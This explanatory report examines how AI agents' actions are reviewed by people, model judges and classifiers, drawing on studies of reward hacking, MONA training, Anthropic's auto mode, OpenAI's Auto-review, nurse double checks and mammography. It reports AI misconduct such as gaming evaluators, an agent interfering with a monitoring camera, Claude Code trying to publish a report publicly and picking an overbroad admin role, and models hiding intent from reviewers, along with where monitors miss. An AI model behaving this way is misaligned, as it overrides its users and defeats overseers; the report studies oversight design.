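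The second study compared three types of summary of finished tasks. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each type was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

The third study added the checklist to the trace, linked each item to the evidence, and compared this interface with the original. The effect sizes are Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

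| Measure | Original | New | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when participants missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The slight rise in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected only with the original interface. So the new design did not change the number of false approvals, but people were more confident in them.

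These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. Only the last effect's 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and only just (0.01 to 1.88). That calculation also treats 22 missed errors as independent, although they came from at most 12 people.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks in the checklist may have reassured people, which would plausibly explain the rise in confidence. They filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a tick. This interface made the agent's account look like verification, whereas Anthropic hides the agent's account from its classifier. On the invoice, a tick beside "supplier phoned" should come from the phone log.

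### Revising until the evaluator approves

An evaluator that judges first drafts well may do worse after several rounds, because each revision is written to win its approval. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, and revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. People with a background in the humanities scored every version by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier ones.

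The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but not depth, detail or style. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier discussion gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores also shrank when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. An evaluator that hasn't seen the earlier rounds may therefore be less likely to inflate its scores, but it also won't know if a proposal has already failed twice. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5, though both models are now old.

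*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) repeated the exercise on a task with right answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into web code and revised the code for each table seven times in response to a judge. On 476 financial tables, average similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On a second set of 272 tables, the average barely changed.

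Picking the best of the eight versions would have improved both averages, but no method of choosing by the judge's scores beat the first version on both sets. The judge often gave different versions the same score. Its feedback doesn't seem to have caused the decline, which was the same size in a comparison without specific feedback. Kim attributes the decline to open-ended rewriting that failed to preserve what was already right. Pan and colleagues' judge came to score the revisions too highly, while the scores from Kim's judge mostly didn't show whether they had helped.

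Comparing answers directly may work better than scoring each one separately. Kim cites an experiment by Landesberg (2026) in which a judge's scores captured 21% of the improvement available from picking the best of several answers. Comparing answers in pairs raised this to 61%. A manager could likewise compare the old and new versions of a proposal side by side instead of asking whether the new one looks good.

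### Training on approvals

Training a model on a manager's verdicts changes how it prepares every later proposal, whereas returning a single invoice does not. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three ways that pressure on an evaluator can act: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt that it keeps using. An agent that stores notes on what the manager liked is a case of the third, because the lesson carries over to later proposals even though the model itself hasn't changed.

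Training usually exposes an evaluator to far more attempts than a budget of two or three revisions does. But Wahi shows that no route is always the most dangerous, because the danger also depends on where the evaluator makes mistakes and whether the agent can reach them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned to reason with an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work as feedback. The model's accuracy improved and then collapsed, while the evaluator's approval kept rising. Giving the evaluator the right answers to just 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse.

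Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, for a harder case, in which nobody can detect the bad behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to make a later evaluation easier to pass. MONA removes that incentive by choosing each action to maximise

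immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the evaluator's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both:

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests were too easy, and programs did badly on separate tests | Lower scores on its own tests, higher on the separate ones |
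| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Decisions depended on nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Agent learned to interfere with the camera | Agent learned the intended behaviour |

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the camera result from the released data. Reward hacking occurred in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA. MONA produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

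Approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of a simulated loan decision, the decisions came to depend on nationality again. Evaluators therefore can't wait for the result before approving, which is a problem for those that are bad at forecasting.

Training an agent with MONA also lowers its score on the measured reward, almost by definition, and keeps it from learning excellent strategies that the evaluator can't understand, such as Move 37. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought existing systems didn't need the method and proposed it for much more capable ones.

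Heath's experiments suggest that a less reliable evaluator could sharply reduce the agent's performance. When a trained model gave approval instead of a perfect evaluator, reward hacking did not return, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time in the best run. Heath trained the agent for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have had enough training to learn the task.

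MONA also doesn't help with a single action that looks good but isn't. The agent still gains by making each step appealing to the evaluator, so the steps have to be small enough for the evaluator to judge. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the behavior the monitor misses survives. A company that trains its agent on the manager's verdicts should therefore expect those verdicts to become less informative, and should have another evaluator whose verdicts aren't used in training.

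### Testing the evaluator before deployment

A design makes several separate assumptions about its evaluator, and a company can test each of them on past or invented cases:

| Assumption | Test |
| --- | --- |
| It returns a usable verdict | Count missing and unreadable verdicts separately from vetoes |
| It can tell good proposals from bad | Compare its verdicts with experts' labels, and report false approvals and false rejections separately |
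| It has the context it needs | Add and remove the policy, the order and other items, and measure the change in errors |
| It reads consent correctly | Pair the same action with valid and invalid permission |
| It judges the action and not the agent's account | Keep the action fixed and vary the explanation; the verdict should stay the same |
| It can foresee consequences | Replay old cases using only what the file held at the time, then compare with what happened |
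| Its confidence falls when it is wrong | Compare its confidence in missed errors with its confidence in correct verdicts |
| It recognises a better revision | Have people who haven't seen the history rank the versions, and compare |
| Approval keeps its meaning during training | Track approval against the true results of cases kept out of training |

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how to compare a judge's scores with experts' scores. The developers run the judge on items that experts have scored, and measure how often the scores match exactly and how far apart they are on average. They then study the mismatches, change the judge's instructions and repeat. The final measurement should use new items, because the instructions will have been adjusted to fit the old ones.

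The experts also need access to facts outside the file, or their labels may repeat the evaluator's mistakes. The company should rerun the tests whenever it changes the agent, because a stronger agent's mistakes can be harder to catch.

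## How well people review, alone and in sequence

A manager who does well in every test before deployment may still approve the two-hundredth payment of the week without checking it properly. A second manager helps only if she catches what the first one missed and both stay as careful as they would be alone.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment on how carefully people approve an agent's actions. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment where the agent asked for permission to act. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.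 The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands (143), compared with 89% (937) for auto mode's classifier. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

That decline is steep, but it explains little of the overall failure. If testers had kept blocking 17% of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have got through. An explanation for most of the misses must therefore apply to people who have just started.

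Differences between people may also explain part of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If fast clickers were more likely than careful readers to reach 50 prompts, they would make up more of the late group, and the rate would fall even if nobody became less attentive.

The experiment has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have read less closely than an engineer whose own database was at risk. People who know they are being evaluated, however, may be more careful than usual. Anthropic developed the classifier and was making the case for it, and it doesn't list the commands it used. It also doesn't report how often the testers wrongly rejected a prompt, and a tester who blocked every prompt would have scored 100%.

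The approval rate of ordinary users can stand in for the testers' missing approval rate on harmless commands. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, nearly all of them presumably harmless. If the testers approved 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, they could barely tell the two apart. When dangerous commands are rare, such a reviewer's approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous by only about a tenth. The classifier's approval lowers it by about nine tenths, if the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of harmless ones, as an earlier version did with harmless actions in real use.

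Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the work.

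### Why people reject plans but not prompts

The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse the agent.

The 97% approval rate alone can't establish that many people click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and one who approved 97% would be slightly too strict. The 39% figure doesn't show that people review plans well either, since nobody has counted how many of the rejected plans were bad. A user may reject a sound plan because reading it gave her a better idea.

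The gap has several possible explanations besides inattention, and they call for different remedies:

| Explanation | Why plans would differ | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can't tell what a command does | A plan is in ordinary language | A plain statement of the effects, or a reviewer who knows the commands |
| People expect every prompt to be harmless, because nearly all of them are | Plans often need changes | Fewer prompts, limited to risky actions |
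| Refusing interrupts work already under way | A plan comes before the work starts | Asking earlier, at a natural pause |
| People assume that the product wouldn't offer a truly dangerous option | A plan is obviously a draft | Saying what the software has and hasn't checked |

The first two explanations fit the tester experiment fairly well. Fresh testers would miss most of the dangerous commands if they couldn't read them, and the decline would follow if testers increasingly expected harmless prompts, which is reasonable after approving 50 safe commands. Anthropic could separate these explanations by asking testers afterwards what the dangerous command would have done.

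Some users have chosen to bypass the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Longer warnings won't help these users, because they never see the prompt.

Reviewing plans makes better use of people's willingness to object, but it can't replace reviewing actions, because a plan to pay invoices might not show the account numbers.

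### What an automated aid does to attention

The AI may cause some of the inattention. In research on automation bias, people make an omission error when they miss a problem that the automated aid didn't flag, and a commission error when they follow its advice even though other available information contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. Only half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. All the students faced the same 100 events, six of which the aid failed to announce. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave a wrong instruction six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the correct information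 was on the screen.

On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Skitka had told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. So people who know that an AI makes mistakes may still not check it.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. But they did much worse on the cases that the aid missed. A company that has a model review actions before its manager does should expect the same pattern, which an average error rate would hide.

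### The argument that oversight wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities needed to oversee them. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, which produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them. Judging even one step properly takes expert knowledge, a grasp of the whole plan and some idea of what could go wrong. Because most steps are routine, she falls back on quick judgements, and people don't easily switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task.

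Over a longer period, the reviewer also does less of the underlying work and gets worse at it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that training can create a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, approvals from tired reviewers will reinforce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage less careful review.

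Their remedies fall into six groups. The last column applies them to the accounts department:

| Group | What it involves | For the payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | The reviewer does some thinking before or during the decision | The manager writes down her own verdict before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | People approve fewer things, in sensible batches, after automatic checks | Software looks for the call note, and the manager sees only the risky payments |
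| Behavioural monitoring | The company tracks review times and rejections, or plants known errors | Somebody slips in a false invoice and records whether the manager spots it |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers practise the task without AI and learn what errors to expect | The manager prepares a few payments by hand each month |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Two managers take turns |
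| Role design | Reviewers have the expertise and don't benefit from approving | Nobody with a target for fast payment approves payments |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, that people may adapt to whatever the company measures, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise and follow through a long plan. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations take attention to read and can increase misplaced trust. For example,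 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study were more confident in their mistakes when they had a better interface. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences works badly if those people are no longer paying attention.

The tester experiment supports only part of the argument. It covers single sessions, so it can't show a loss of skill over months. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely on self-reports, early studies and research on older kinds of automation. The experiment also found poor review from the start, which overload might explain but a gradual decline can't.

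They also face the harder question of why a person should handle routine approvals at all if a classifier catches so much more. Their list already includes automatic checks for whatever needs no human judgement, so the disagreement is about how much that leaves for people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Two people watching the same automation

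A company with a tired reviewer might add a second one. If each reviewer independently misses 31% of problems, together they miss about 10%.

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested this with 144 students in the flight simulation, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Each pair shared one display and one aid and gave a single response, so there was no separate second verdict.

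Crews and individuals did about equally badly. Across all conditions, they made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each, and having a partner had no significant effect. If pairs had missed an event only when two independent observers would both have missed it, they would have averaged about 0.6 omission errors. With 48 crews of each kind, the study should have detected a difference that large, but it could easily have missed a benefit of half an error.

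The experiment also tested simple remedies. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation nor telling people in training that they must verify had any effect. Explaining what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them, reduced commission errors from 3.84 with the standard training to 2.59, but left omission errors unchanged. This modestly supports the training Mitchell and colleagues propose, and suggests that small print telling users to check an AI's work does little.

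People may also try less hard when somebody else shares the job, which psychologists call social loafing. In the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated process among other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Participants with partners who understood that only the team's performance would count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the partners' combined findings were no better than one person's. Those who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and in their case the second person improved the team's results.

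Adding a second reviewer can bring no benefit if each person finds 25% fewer failures when working in a pair. For example, if one person alone finds 90% of failures and each member of a pair finds 67.5%, the two together find 89%, assuming they review independently.

The task was parallel monitoring rather than one person judging another's verdict. *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports an earlier experiment with a simulated chemical plant in which participants were likewise told that a crewmate was doing the same monitoring task at the same time. So people can make less effort merely because they know somebody else is checking, before they learn what that person decided.

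Telling people that they are accountable does not always make them feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable airline pilots were for their performance in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

### Nurses checking medicines

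Hospitals have used double checks for decades, often with two nurses confirming the drug, the dose and the patient. In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, meaning that neither nurse was to tell the other what the answer should be.

Only 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%) got an independent check. For 92.5%, the first nurse told the second at least one detail that the second was supposed to verify, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. Error rates were almost the same with a double check (72 per 100 doses) and without one (71 per 100). These rates are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and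 conditions, the odds ratio for an error with a double check was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so a moderate benefit remains possible.

So the second nurse had usually heard part of the first nurse's answer before looking herself. Each check took her more than six minutes on average. On paper, the hospital complied almost completely with its policy.

Where double checks were optional, nurses did them for about a quarter of doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. These checks were hardly ever independent either. The error rate may have been lower because nurses asked for help when they had a real doubt, which focused both people on it. But the checks weren't assigned at random, so the doses or the nurses may have differed in other ways.

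Two people checking work together can discuss the step that contains an error and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in prescribing or preparing drugs could still be corrected when two nurses did their double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports a randomised simulation with 82 nurses. They worked in pairs through sets of medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking singly and sometimes as two separate checkers. Single checks found 66.3% of errors and independent double checks found 77.7%.

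The second check helped, but only about half as much as a fully independent check would have. Two independent checks at 66.3% each would find 88.6% of errors. Part of the shortfall is probably due to some errors being hard for everybody to detect. The trial also found evidence of loafing, mainly among nurses with less than five years' experience, whose detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair. For them, double checking brought no significant gain (67.0%, compared with 73.0% for single checks). For experienced nurses, it raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5%. Oddly, the less experienced nurses did better than the experienced ones when checking alone, so the exact split by experience deserves some caution. The double check added about five minutes per set of medicines.

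An earlier simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found that double checks caught more errors but left many undetected. Evidence from real wards is more limited. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm, partly because most studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent.

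### Radiologists reading mammograms

Breast screening provides much better data on second reviews, because later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. A missed cancer is equivalent to a false approval, and recalling a healthy woman for more tests to a false rejection.

In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader alone. That is a worthwhile gain in a programme that finds about five per 1,000.

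Breast screening programmes differ in whether the second reader sees the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson et al., 2021) compared the two arrangements among 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time after seeing that decision and 69.8% of the time without seeing it. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they had seen that decision.

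In England, a disagreement between the two readers goes to arbitration by a third reader or a group, so a case misses that extra review if the second reader defers to the first. Of the women recalled after any arbitration, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader hadn't seen the first decision, compared with 20.6% when the second reader had. The share of all women found to have cancer was about the same. These differences are small, and differences between centres may explain some of them, since first readers also recalled fewer women where second readers worked blind, even though first readers always decide before there is another decision to see.

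Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of a programme without arbitration. Blind second reading found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% when the second reader knew the first decision, but it led to more biopsies with benign results. When either of two reviewers can flag a case, they usually catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI replaced most of the second readings. A program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment.

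The radiologists also knew the AI's risk score. For the riskier examinations, they first read the images unmarked, then looked again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women:

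| Measure | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The first difference is statistically significant. The difference in the last row isn't, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in that rate with AI-supported reading, and it did. Radiologists also did 44.2% less reading, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

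So fewer human reviews gave better results, even though the radiologists knew the AI's assessment. Because the trial compared whole arrangements, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from sorting the examinations, from the marks or from the instruction about the top 1%.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish project, the AI gave its own verdict. The same review reports that one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did AI alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the project's other arrangement, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional double reading.

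### When a person has the last word over an AI

Screening might be an unusually good case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, according to MIT Sloan. Combinations tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. They also did better where people alone outperformed AI alone.

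Approving an action is a decision. If the AI evaluator is the better judge, a person with the final say needs to know when to overrule it, and a weaker judge is often bad at this. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives an example from the analysis in which an AI alone detected fake reviews with 73% accuracy, and giving people the final decision made the results worse. Anthropic's testers would also have been poor final judges. They approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, though they might have been more careful if they had known about the block.

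These averages come from older AI systems and very mixed tasks, and stronger AI could change the result in either direction. A more accurate AI leaves less for people to correct, but it might also tell them more clearly where it is unsure. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that the design of such experiments has made it harder for people to learn and to adapt how they work with the AI, and calls for experiments that build in learning and test its effects. This objection matters somewhat for a manager who will work with the same agent for years, but less for someone who never finds out about her mistakes and so cannot learn from them.

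### What the useful second reviews had in common

The table compares the second reviews by what the second reviewer knew:

| Second review | What the second reviewer knew | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-pilot in the flight simulation | Same display and aid, joint response | No measurable gain |
| Partner monitoring automation, only the team's result counts | That somebody else was also checking | No gain |
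| The same, with individual feedback expected | That somebody else was also checking | Gain |
| Required double checks in Sydney | Usually part of the first nurse's answer | No measurable gain |
| Independent double checks in simulation | Not the first nurse's findings | Errors found rose from 66.3% to 77.7% |
| AI-supported mammography | The AI's risk score, and marks on riskier images | Cancers found rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with less reading |

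Hiding the first verdict seems to help, but it can't be the whole explanation. The partners monitoring automation failed even though they worked in parallel, and the Swedish radiologists succeeded even though they knew the AI's score. The AI examined images differently from the radiologists. Its developers had trained it on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier images on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. A second nurse who has heard the name of the drug adds much less that is new to the first nurse's check.

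Reviewers' effort also affects how much a second review helps. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* provides the clearest evidence, because similar pairs gained only when each person expected to be assessed individually. The benefit was also larger where the extra attention went to doubtful cases, as with the optional checks in Sydney and the high-risk mammograms, although neither comparison isolates that factor.

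Mammography also shows that people can review well even when problems are rare and there are many cases to check. Only about five or six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds, and most of the radiologists in the Swedish trial read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Without AI, they found nearly three quarters of the cancers, while Anthropic's testers found about one dangerous command in seven. The radiologists have years of training, look for one kind of problem in a standard image, and do this as a dedicated job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to finish something else.

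None of these studies had two people judge an AI agent's proposed action one after the other, and none let the reviewer ask for a revised version. Nurses and radiologists work to fairly settled standards, whereas an agent may propose almost anything and give a persuasive reason for it. The evidence is therefore more useful for ruling out weak designs than for predicting how well a good one would work.

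Having a second person click through the same permission prompts is a weak design. If two testers each independently blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, and either could stop the action, together they would block 25%. Matching the classifier would take about 15 testers, and people who know that 14 others are checking would probably try less hard.

A second review of a £48,000 payment to a new account can be worth the time if the company sets it up differently. The second manager gets the invoice and the supplier's old details, but not the first manager's verdict. She phones the supplier herself instead of reading the note of an earlier call, and records her decision before comparing it with her colleague's. She reviews only a few payments, at a set time, and later finds out which decisions she got wrong.

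## How deployed agents combine the parts

People are bad at reviewing long streams of routine prompts. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands. Companies that run agents at scale therefore try to avoid sending routine actions to people. Fixed rules let most actions through, a model reviews the rest, and a person sees the few that remain.

### One action on its way to a denial

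Inside Anthropic, Claude Code once tried to upload a report to an internal drive. The upload failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

Fixed rules apply first. Without review, Anthropic lets Claude Code read and search files, because this changes nothing, and edit files inside the project, because the user can check the edits in the version history. Publishing a report fits neither rule, so the action went to auto mode's classifier, which denied it. Claude then asked the user what to do. Leaking data is now in a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

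Sometimes a revised action would accomplish the task. When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, although a narrower role would have been enough. The classifier caught the mismatch.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands without network access. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, it has to ask for approval. Under Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent answers these requests in place of the user.

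The documentation in OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's posts on auto mode allow a fairly close comparison:

| | Auto-review | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs without model review | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules allow | Reading, searching, edits inside the project, and whatever the user's narrow rules allow |
| Goes to the evaluator | Requests to cross the boundary, such as a blocked network connection | Everything else, including most shell commands and handing work to another agent |
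| What the evaluator sees | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and results, and the exact request | User's messages and agent's tool calls, with a few facts about the code repository |
| What a denial returns | The reason, and an instruction to take a materially safer route or ask the user | The reason, and an instruction to look for a safer route |
| When the loop stops | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session |
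| What happens then | Codex abandons the turn | The user approves actions by hand; if no user is present, the process ends |

Both companies also tell the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround.

Codex and Claude Code differ more in which actions they send to review than in their stop rules. A command that deletes files in the project folder would usually run inside Codex's sandbox without review, while in Claude Code it would go to the classifier. OpenAI's reviewer receives the results of earlier tool calls and can look up missing facts, so unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can determine where the agent found an account number.

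The longer an agent works, the more likely it is to reach auto mode's session limit. At the 0.4% rate of false blocks that Anthropic measured in March, an agent that did nothing wrong would be denied 20 times in about 5,000 tool calls. OpenAI's limit is instead based on the rate of denials within a single turn, meaning the agent's work on one user message. If the reviewer denies 1% of requests, 50 reviews would produce 0.5 denials on average, so ten denials are a strong sign that something is wrong.

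A Codex user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer is told of the user's approval but still checks the retry, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users waive the rule. OpenAI separates timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action is unsafe.

### OpenAI's count of 10,000 actions

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from use inside OpenAI:

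| What happened | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Continued by a safer route after denial | 4 |
| Stopped to ask the user after denial | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests. Auto-review reduced that to three, although the ratio depends on the work and on how the company sets up the sandbox.

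The count doesn't measure how many of the 713 approved actions were bad or how many of the seven denied ones were harmless. For false approvals, Trębacz and colleagues report the reviewer's recall on synthetic tests, which is the share of bad actions it denies. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, such as moving data the user didn't mean to move. For attacks that plant instructions in outside material, it was 99.3% on three kinds of attack and 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. According to OpenAI, most of the misses in the wider test weren't serious enough to block.

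On a third test, MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1%. A case counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in the sequence, which is easier than catching a particular one.

If all seven denials were correct and recall on real requests was also 90.3%, the reviewer would have let through about one bad action among the 713. If recall was only 50%, it would have let through about seven. Synthetic tests can't show which estimate is closer to the true number.

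Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model's requests may look harmless, and Auto-review doesn't review what happens inside the sandbox. They recommend separate monitoring that includes the model's written reasoning.

OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring. After a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it concluded that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across most deployments. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitoring system sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen for further review. Auto-review could use the same method to look for false approvals.

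### Anthropic's flagged sessions

In the flagged sessions that Anthropic examined, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

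Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Engineers working on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

The rates also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions contain more to flag, the rate would be 2.4% for the same number of harmful sessions. Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

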